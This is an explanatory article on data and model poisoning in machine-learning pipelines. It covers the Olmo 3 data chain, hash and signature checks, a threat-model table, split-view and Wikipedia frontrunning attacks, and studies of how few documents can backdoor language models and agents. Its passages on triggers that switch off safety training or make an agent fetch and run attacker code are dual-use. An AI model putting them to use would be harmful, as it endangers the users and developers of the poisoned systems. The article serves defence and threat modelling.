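# Data and model poisoning in machine-learning pipelines: provenance records, integrity checks and federated-learning defences

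## What poisoning is and where it can enter a training pipeline

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, and poisoning is an attack on that learning. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, changes or removes training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an insider might add a few mislabelled photographs to the training set of a face-recognition system. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers directly with the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its files, or the updates that participants send during shared training. A supplier who alters a model before customers download it is one example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

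Poisoning is older than deep learning. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, 2012) attacked a standard classifier that they had trained to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data and the algorithm. Adding one crafted image to 100 clean ones raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in their example runs. The first image backdoors followed in 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign if it carried a certain sticker, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017) did something similar to face recognition. Attention has since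 moved to language models and their web-scale training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor.

### Why a few examples can steer a model

Suppose the model is a straight line and the training data are the five points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). Least squares picks the line with the smallest average squared error, which here is y = x, which passes through every point. If an attacker moves the last point to (5, −5), the best-fitting line becomes y = 4 − x. It slopes down instead of up, and at x = 6 it predicts −2 where the original line predicted 6.

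Four of the five points still lie exactly on the old line, y = x, but the fifth has an error of 10. Its square is 100, so the squared errors average 20 over the five points. The line y = 4 − x has errors of 2, 0, 2, 4 and 4, and their squares average 8. Minimising the average squared error therefore gives moderate errors on the unaltered points in exchange for a much smaller error on the attacker's point. The further out the attacker puts that point, the more it shifts the fitted line.

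Testing the new line on honest data would reveal that something was wrong, but a small change makes the attack much harder to detect. If every point also has a second input, a flag that is 0 on the four honest points and 1 on the moved one, the best fit of y = a + bx + c × flag is a = 0, b = 1 and c = −10, with zero error on all five points. The model is exactly right unless the flag is 1, which lowers every answer by 10. The moved point alone determines c because the flag is 0 on every honest point. Neural networks are far more complicated than lines and often minimise other measures of error, but their training also lowers an average over examples, and a few poisoned examples can determine how the model responds to a feature that honest data almost never contains.

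### The basic terms

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The backdoored street-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues misreads stop signs that carry a trigger, which can be as plain as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have accepted it.

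Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse in general. NIST describes an early case in which attackers filled spam with words from legitimate mail, and the filter that trained on it began to block legitimate mail as well. This damage usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. Other attackers want the model to give the wrong answer, without a trigger, only on a few inputs they have picked in advance. Poisoned examples can also have correct labels. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, points out that these "clean-label" examples, whose features the attacker has altered, survive inspections that would expose a flipped label at once.

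Papers on poisoning often report two numbers. The poison rate is the share of the training data that an attacker has poisoned, measured in documents or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Chen and colleagues added about 50 images to a training set of about 600,000, a poison rate of roughly 0.008%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In their attack, the system identified more than 90% of the triggered pictures as the person the attacker had chosen. When the trigger was a single image instead of a general pattern, five poisoned samples were enough.

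### What does not count as poisoning

An attacker can also leave training alone and manipulate the finished model through its inputs, which NIST calls evasion. For instance, changing a few pixels of a picture can make the model misread it. Evasion doesn't change the model, so the next user gets normal answers, whereas a poisoned model keeps its fault wherever it is used. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, also work through inputs, although classifications vary. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists jailbreaks, data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as three separate families of attacks that use data against a model. For someone guarding a training pipeline, it is more useful to separate attacks during training from attacks on the finished model, because no check on training data will stop a jailbreak. A backdoor involves both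 stages, since the attacker has to plant the behaviour during training and later present the trigger.

Data can also be bad without anyone intending harm. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, treat hallucination (confident false output, to which noisy data contributes) mainly as a reliability problem rather than a security one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly distinguishes poisoning from model collapse, the decline of generative models that train on synthetic data from models like themselves, because only poisoning involves an attacker with a strategy. However, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that an untargeted attack and an arbitrary system fault look the same to a detector.

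How much harm a poisoned example does depends on how the attacker chooses it. Biggio and colleagues started with an ordinary image of a digit and gave it the wrong label, as a careless annotator might. As they refined the image, the error rose well above what the random mislabelling had caused. A pipeline that copes with a given share of honest mistakes may therefore not cope with the same share of poisoned examples.

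### One model from crawl to reuse

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model from beginning to end. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

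Poisoned data can first enter the pipeline during collection. About 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so anyone who can publish a page could supply training data. Another 14% come from academic PDFs that the institute's own crawler gathered, and 7% are code from GitHub. Some data passed through several datasets before reaching the institute. One set of scientific papers came from Proof-Pile-2, which had taken it from RedPajama, so the institute relies on both. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains to which the dataset still pointed.

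Filtering then cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The filters check for spam, adult sites, unusual length, strings of symbols and repetition. A fluent, well-formed malicious page can pass all of these checks.

Nobody can label 9.7 billion documents by hand, so programs do it. A classifier gives each page a quality score, which affects whether the page enters the training mix and how often it appears there. The team trained this classifier partly on collections of questions, answers and chats that others had published, so comparatively small outside datasets help select trillions of tokens. Google's Gemma 3 models flagged personal information in the PDFs. In both cases the pipeline depends on the labelling program and on whoever supplied its training data.

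During pretraining, the large first stage of training on general text, trust shifts to the people and software with access to the machines, up to 1,024 processors for the larger model. Anyone who can write to a checkpoint can poison the model directly. The team followed the main run with what it calls midtraining, a shorter run on 100 billion tokens of selected data. About 57% of that data comes from synthetic datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit posts as quiz questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. The data suppliers at this stage therefore include rival model makers and, indirectly, Reddit users.

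Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, uses far less data than pre-training, so a few bad examples make up a larger share. For the 32-billion-parameter "thinking" model, Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.25 million prompts for the first of these stages, some 76,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Other models, including DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. The team removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, so it evidently expected the new model to pick up some traits of the models that wrote the answers. The next stage teaches preferences from pairs of answers, labelled solely by which model wrote them, with the answer from a large Qwen model marked as better than the one from a tiny Qwen model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, programs or a judging model score the model's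 attempts on roughly 100,000 prompts, and whoever controls the scoring influences what the model learns.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes another open model, required outside datasets to have a permissive licence and a documented, reproducible collection procedure. It then assessed them by provider, scientific impact and whether people or machines had written the data. These criteria are sensible proxies for quality, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone has tampered with the data.

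Finished model and data files have to be hosted somewhere. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to weights (parameters) and training data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anyone who downloads them trusts the platform, the accounts that can upload to it, and the link. Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained pre-trained models in 2017 and found that attackers often had opportunities to substitute a poisoned model.

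A model built on another model can inherit its faults. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of American traffic signs to read Swedish ones, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. People who build on Olmo 3 can at least look up what went into it, which is unusual. *What Carries Forward* (2026) examined 27 releases that included weights but not everything needed to reproduce them. It found that 23 adequately documented the size of the training corpus, five adequately documented how the developer acquired it, and none adequately documented its make-up by subject area.

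### Digests and digital signatures

Files change hands at every one of these stages, and the receiver needs to know whether a file was altered on the way. The receiver can check this with a digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any size. The common function SHA-256 always gives a digest of 64 characters. The same file always has the same digest, and the smallest change produces a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as a given one, so a receiver who recomputes the digest and gets the published value can be confident that the received file is identical to the original.

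Data teams already use hashes routinely to remove duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, describes removing exact duplicates by content hash, and for Olmo 3 the same step discarded 67% of the web documents that had survived the first filters. A fast, weak hash function is enough for finding duplicates, but guarding against an attacker requires a cryptographic one.

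Someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest published next to it. Digital signatures address this problem with a pair of keys. Signing software combines the publisher's private key with the file's digest to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the file, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. The publisher must keep the private key secret, and the receiver must get the right public key from a trustworthy source. Even then, a valid signature shows only that the key's holder signed those exact bytes, so a dataset poisoned before signing will still pass every check.

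### Federated learning

Olmo 3 has one owner who holds all the data. Federated learning trains a model without such an owner. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, whose data is often too private or too large to upload. In each round, a coordinating server sends the current model, with parameters θ, to a selection of participants, called clients. Client k trains the model on its own data, arrives at parameters θₖ, and returns only its update, Δₖ = θₖ − θ. The server averages the n updates and sets the new parameters to θ + η(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n, where η is a step size. Shejwalkar and colleagues name Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri among the products that use the method.

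In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot screen that data for poisoned examples. A malicious client can train on poisoned examples, which is data poisoning, or skip the training and send arbitrary numbers, which is model poisoning. Like a fitted line, a plain average can be shifted by a single extreme value. If four clients each send +0.2 for some parameter and a fifth sends −4.8, the average is −0.8, and the shared model moves in the opposite direction to the first four updates. Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with formulas designed to tolerate some malicious updates.

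## Writing the threat model: who can change what

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they could reach and what they would gain. For a training pipeline, it can be a table that lists every input to training and, for each one, who can write to it, what those people know, what they might want and when someone would notice a change. The table helps the team decide which defences are worth adopting.

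### Filling in the table

The list of inputs should cover much more than datasets. For Olmo 3, it would include the quality classifier, the outside models that wrote answers and the programs that scored the model's attempts. It should also include code. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack that manipulates only the random numbers used in training, yet can make a model less accurate on categories the attacker picks. Data that a system gathers while it runs is also an input, though it is easily forgotten. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings, so an attacker who has taken over a sensor can write to the training set.

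The next column lists everyone who can write to the input between its creation and the training run. Write access is often partial. For example, an attacker can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software determines whether the file is labelled malicious. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a label limit, and an attacker who faces it has to rely on clean-label poison.

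Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and can at most query the model. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, but defenders should still test against it because it is the worst case. A team that publishes its data filters should assume that attackers have run them.

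The threat model should state the attacker's goal specifically. Some backdoors, for example, switch off a language model's safety training whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Poisoning can also help an attacker learn private facts about the rest of the training data, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

The last column should list a specific check and when it happens. "We would see it in testing" is a fair answer for untargeted poisoning but not for a backdoor. If nobody would notice the change until after training, the team needs either a check earlier in the pipeline or the money to train again.

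The table below does this for an imaginary company that downloads an open language model, trains it further on web pages and on examples that a contractor labels, and then improves it by federated learning on customers' phones.

| Who | What they can write to | What they know | What they might want | When someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside web author | Their own pages, comments on other sites, wiki articles, expired domains they buy | Public dataset lists and filters, but not which pages the company will use | To make the model repeat a claim, or to plant a backdoor | Within hours if a moderator sees it; possibly never if the crawler gets there first |
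| Data supplier or labeller | The examples and labels in their own batches | The labelling instructions and perhaps the model's purpose | To favour a client or product, or to plant a backdoor | Before training, if a second person labels a sample; clean-label poison may pass |
| Model publisher | Every parameter and file of the base model | Everything about the base model, little about the company's own data | To plant a backdoor that reaches many customers | Possibly not until someone uses the trigger |
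| Insider | Whatever their account can reach: data, code, checkpoints, perhaps logs | Nearly everything, including the defences | Sabotage, or a backdoor to use or sell | At the next comparison with an independent record, unless they can edit that too |
| Federated client | Its own data and its own update, in each round it joins | The current shared model, which the server sends it | To degrade the model or plant a backdoor | Within a few rounds if accuracy drops; a backdoor may stay hidden |

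In the entry for model publishers, we assume that the company's own training will not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived both fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and extra safety training. Backdoors planted by federated clients are usually less durable, and most fade if the malicious clients stop taking part regularly.

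The company should also record whom it trusts. If it trusts its engineers, a digest they compute and store is good evidence that a file has not changed. Otherwise, somebody else has to hold the digest.

### Web pages that change after someone lists them

The first row of the table covers the largest group of people. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates what they could do. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. If a website's domain name has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who train on it see different content.

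The attack is cheap. In 2023, the 0.01% share mentioned earlier would have cost $60 for either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a larger list. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces. Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection of its images.

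The researchers bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets they studied to find out whether anyone still downloaded them. Their server logged the requests and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

A buyer of expired domains can change the pictures but not the captions, a restriction known as a label limit. To test whether this would stop an attack, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model gave the targeted image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

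The remedy is to publish a digest of each image with the list, so that a downloader can discard any image that has changed. By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets, including LAION-400M, had added SHA-256 digests. Carlini and colleagues had added an option to check these digests to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

However, three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no digests. FaceScrub and another face dataset, PubFig, published them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Checking also rejects harmless changes, because a digest changes even when a website only resizes a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have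 discarded 62% of the available images, which gives developers a reason to leave it off. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches one. The threat model should therefore record whether the team's downloader checks digests and what it does with mismatches.

### Edits timed just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, which they call frontrunning, doesn't require lasting control over a page. Developers who train on Wikipedia use full snapshots of it, which come out twice a month for the English edition. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot that captures the vandalised text keeps it permanently. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can vandalise it shortly before.

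Because the snapshot process works through the articles in a regular order, the researchers could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edit history, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated from these two results that an attacker could get malicious edits into a snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and smaller editions were often easier targets because their snapshots run more predictably. The attack requires only the effort of editing. But the researchers made no edits, and they expect bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

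They proposed two fixes. If the snapshot process took articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit. Editors catch vandalism in 2.5 hours on average, so only about a tenth of articles would be exposed. Alternatively, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth of what it would be after five minutes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. A developer who does not know whether Wikimedia has adopted either fix can get much the same protection by using an older snapshot and removing text that editors have since reverted.

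### How many comments would reach the training data

Expired domains and Wikipedia make up a small part of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, a route that is less certain to work but covers much more of the web. This attacker cannot see the developer's data or code and does not know which pages a crawler will collect, so they post widely and rely on some of the text reaching the training data.

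Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through by multiplying three probabilities:

p = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability is conditional on the page having passed the earlier steps. For the first, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran a program that extracts plain text from web pages. In 71.9% of cases the comment was still there. Finally they applied the filters from Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3's pretraining data. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. That leaves 5.5%, so

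p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%, about one page in 750.

An attacker who wants n poisoned pages in the corpus must try about n/p pages. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, this comes to about 186,000. Because p is a product, halving any factor doubles the number of pages the attacker must try. If 36% of comments survived extraction instead of 71.9%, that number would rise to about 372,000. A developer who stripped out all comments at that step would block this route.

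The estimate could be too high or too low. The 3.4% counts every page with comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found forms that needed no account on only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%. If the attacker could use only those pages, p would fall to 0.03% and the number of pages would rise to about 820,000. But the calculation also counts attempts on pages with no comment section, which a sensible attacker would skip, so the 3.4% offers weaker protection than the other two factors.

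The filters also did little to single out the malicious text. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on the result.

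Ad networks also place outsiders' content on a great many sites, but the ads were lost at the extraction step. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, so 92.9% of the roughly one million ad slots that Graf and colleagues examined were empty placeholders, and none contained a text ad. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most ads appeared, but usually inside frames that browsers isolate from the rest of the page, so the extracted text did not include them. The little text that came through was Google's own topic suggestions and stray code. This protection is a side effect of how ad networks deliver ads. It doesn't cover sponsored articles, which site owners publish as part of the page and which the study left out.

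Graf and colleagues simulated all the comment injections to avoid harming real sites. They altered saved pages and tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, a common website program. Real sites may have spam defences that cannot be seen in a saved page. Graf and colleagues also tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline, so a developer with different filters would need to measure its own survival rates before relying on the 0.13%.

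### Incidents so far

Documented poisoning attacks are much rarer than experiments. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list three cases. The clearest is Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and took it down after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues treat these attempts as established but do not say whether they succeeded. The third case rests on a report in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, that someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would misclassify it.

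All three systems kept learning from public input after release, so their owners had little time to notice poisoned data before it took effect. A team that trains in batches has more time to inspect its data.

Suspicious signs can also have innocent explanations. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions for websites that seemed to have changed hands and now served different images, as they would after a split-view attack. They found three. One belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. The other two still had the same owners, who had let their domain registrations lapse and had re-encoded their images. The researchers also searched LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, but searches of two image datasets are weak evidence about text datasets.

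Demonstrations are another kind of evidence. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a security non-profit's list of ten major risks for language-model applications, lists Tay and PoisonGPT together in its reading list. For PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security hid a doctored model on Hugging Face and then explained how it had done so. This is good evidence that a model publisher could do this, but not that criminals have done it.

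### Two ways of classifying poisoning

The NIST taxonomy and the OWASP entry are common starting points for a threat model, but they divide the subject differently. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort data poisoning by its effect for models that classify or predict. They class untargeted poisoning as an attack on availability, because it can make the model useless to everyone, and targeted poisoning and backdoors as attacks on integrity. Model poisoning is a separate class that can have any of these effects. For generative models, they put data and model poisoning together under supply-chain attacks. They also record what each attack requires, such as control over training data, labels or source code.

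OWASP instead classifies data poisoning by the stage at which the data enters: pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding, which converts text into numerical vectors. It calls all data poisoning an integrity attack. It also stretches the term by including examples of users who accidentally reveal confidential information and attackers who manipulate a finished model through its prompts. Some of its countermeasures, such as vetting suppliers and keeping every version of a dataset, are directly relevant to poisoning, but others, such as letting the model look up documents to reduce hallucinations, have little to do with it.

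Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, call OWASP's top ten an invaluable operational checklist that does not aim to be a scholarly taxonomy. NIST's categories of access, knowledge and goals correspond closely to the columns of a threat model. OWASP's entry is then useful as a checklist for finding missing rows, such as the text that a company converts into embeddings.

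### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers will have to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning.

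The article sets no maximum poison rate and prescribes no test. It requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, and a written threat model is an obvious way to justify the choice of measures. The article describes model poisoning as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, which clearly covers a malicious model publisher but less clearly covers a federated client that sends false updates. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also does not clearly cover an insider who has legitimate access.

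None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The Annex III uses include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news report on the deal behind the amendment. The Annex I uses are safety components in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", have separate obligations under Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, discusses.

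## Estimating how much poison would be enough

A threat model identifies who can write to the training data, but a defender also needs to know how much poison an attacker would have to add. If poison works only above a certain share of the data, larger training sets are harder to poison because reaching that share takes more text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger sets are more exposed because they take in more outside text while the attacker's work stays the same.

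The two answers can differ by a factor of several hundred. Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the tokens. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, compared with the 250 documents they needed.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

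The researchers planted a harmless backdoor that made the model produce random nonsense after the trigger, which is easy to measure in a model that has only been through pretraining. They used perplexity, which is low for fluent, predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

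The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the set for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

A second experiment tested switching from English to German after the trigger. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Poisoned examples were less effective when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples the model processes before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

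The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour, for which the true threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250, so it may not apply to others. The models tested had also not yet been trained as assistants. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, and brief fine-tuning nearly eliminated it. But that fine-tuning directly countered the backdoor by teaching the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot choose training data that counters it so directly.

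The experiments also did not reach the scale of current models. The largest training set that Souly and colleagues poisoned was about 23 times smaller than Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. In that mix, 250 of their poisoned documents would make up about one token in 14 million.

### Poisoned instructions and preferences

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless examples, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned examples in which a trigger accompanied a harmful request and the answer complied. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The formula that best fitted their results was

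success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, this gives a β of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. A hundred times more data would cost the attacker four more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than the weak dependence on n.

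The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a sixteenth of its highest setting, they needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20.

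The order of the data also mattered. Poison was most effective when it was spread evenly through the Llama dataset, as ordinary shuffling does. When all the poison came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. A team that must use a batch from a less trusted supplier might train on it first and finish with its most trusted data. Souly and colleagues did not test this as a defence, and it would need testing with other behaviours before anyone relied on it.

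Much less is known about doses for other kinds of post-training data. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues, who needed only 100 poisoned instruction examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. They also cite successful attacks on preference data, which consists of pairs of ranked answers. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data for a reward model, which scores answers during later training, and Fu and colleagues attacked methods that learn from the pairs directly. None of these experiments varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and many reported the amount of poison only as a percentage. Preference data has no equivalent of the 250-document figure.

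### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Developers can control who supplies their post-training data more easily than they can control the web, so it matters whether poison from pretraining survives clean post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The post-training had three clean stages: training on example conversations and commands, training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

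The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary string, a company's name inside a file path, which a user's own request might contain. The other was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the command at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs.

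| Model size | Ordinary string, 32 tries | Ordinary string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

For the columns showing 32 tries, the researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. This can make a rare failure look common. If every try had the same independent chance q of success, the figure would be 1 − (1 − q)³², so a q of 1.8% would give 44%. The measured figure for the rare string was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts or in certain training runs. On the prompts that succeeded at least once, the agent issued the command in about 17% of tries. On the other 89.5% of prompts, it never did.

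Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which machine they break into, but the single-try figure is the right one for estimating the chance that a particular encounter goes wrong.

The results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. With the ordinary string, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over 32 tries. The quality of the poison mattered even more. The researchers compared two ways of writing the documents, and at the same rate and model size, one reached 3.2% and the other 92.7%. A team that tests its pipeline with poorly written poison could greatly overestimate how safe the pipeline is.

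Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The rare-string backdoor was also hard to detect by triggering it at that point, with a success rate of 0.4% over 32 tries. The rate rose to 13.1% after the first stage of post-training, when the model learned the conversation format that agents use.

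However, a poisoning rate of 0.1% is high. It amounts to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. By the estimate in the previous section, an attacker who relied on web comments would have to try about 370 million pages to get that many documents into the training data.

To test smaller doses, Hu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with the rare string at lower poison rates, one run per rate. Over 32 tries, the success rate fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The test had 1,000 prompts, so the last two figures represent about 8 and 14 prompts, and the researchers attributed the apparent rise to noise. Without the trigger, the agent never issued the command. These results are decent evidence that a weak backdoor can persist at the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, but a poor basis for predicting how often it would work. Nobody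 has reported equivalent runs for the ordinary string, which was a much more effective trigger at 0.1%.

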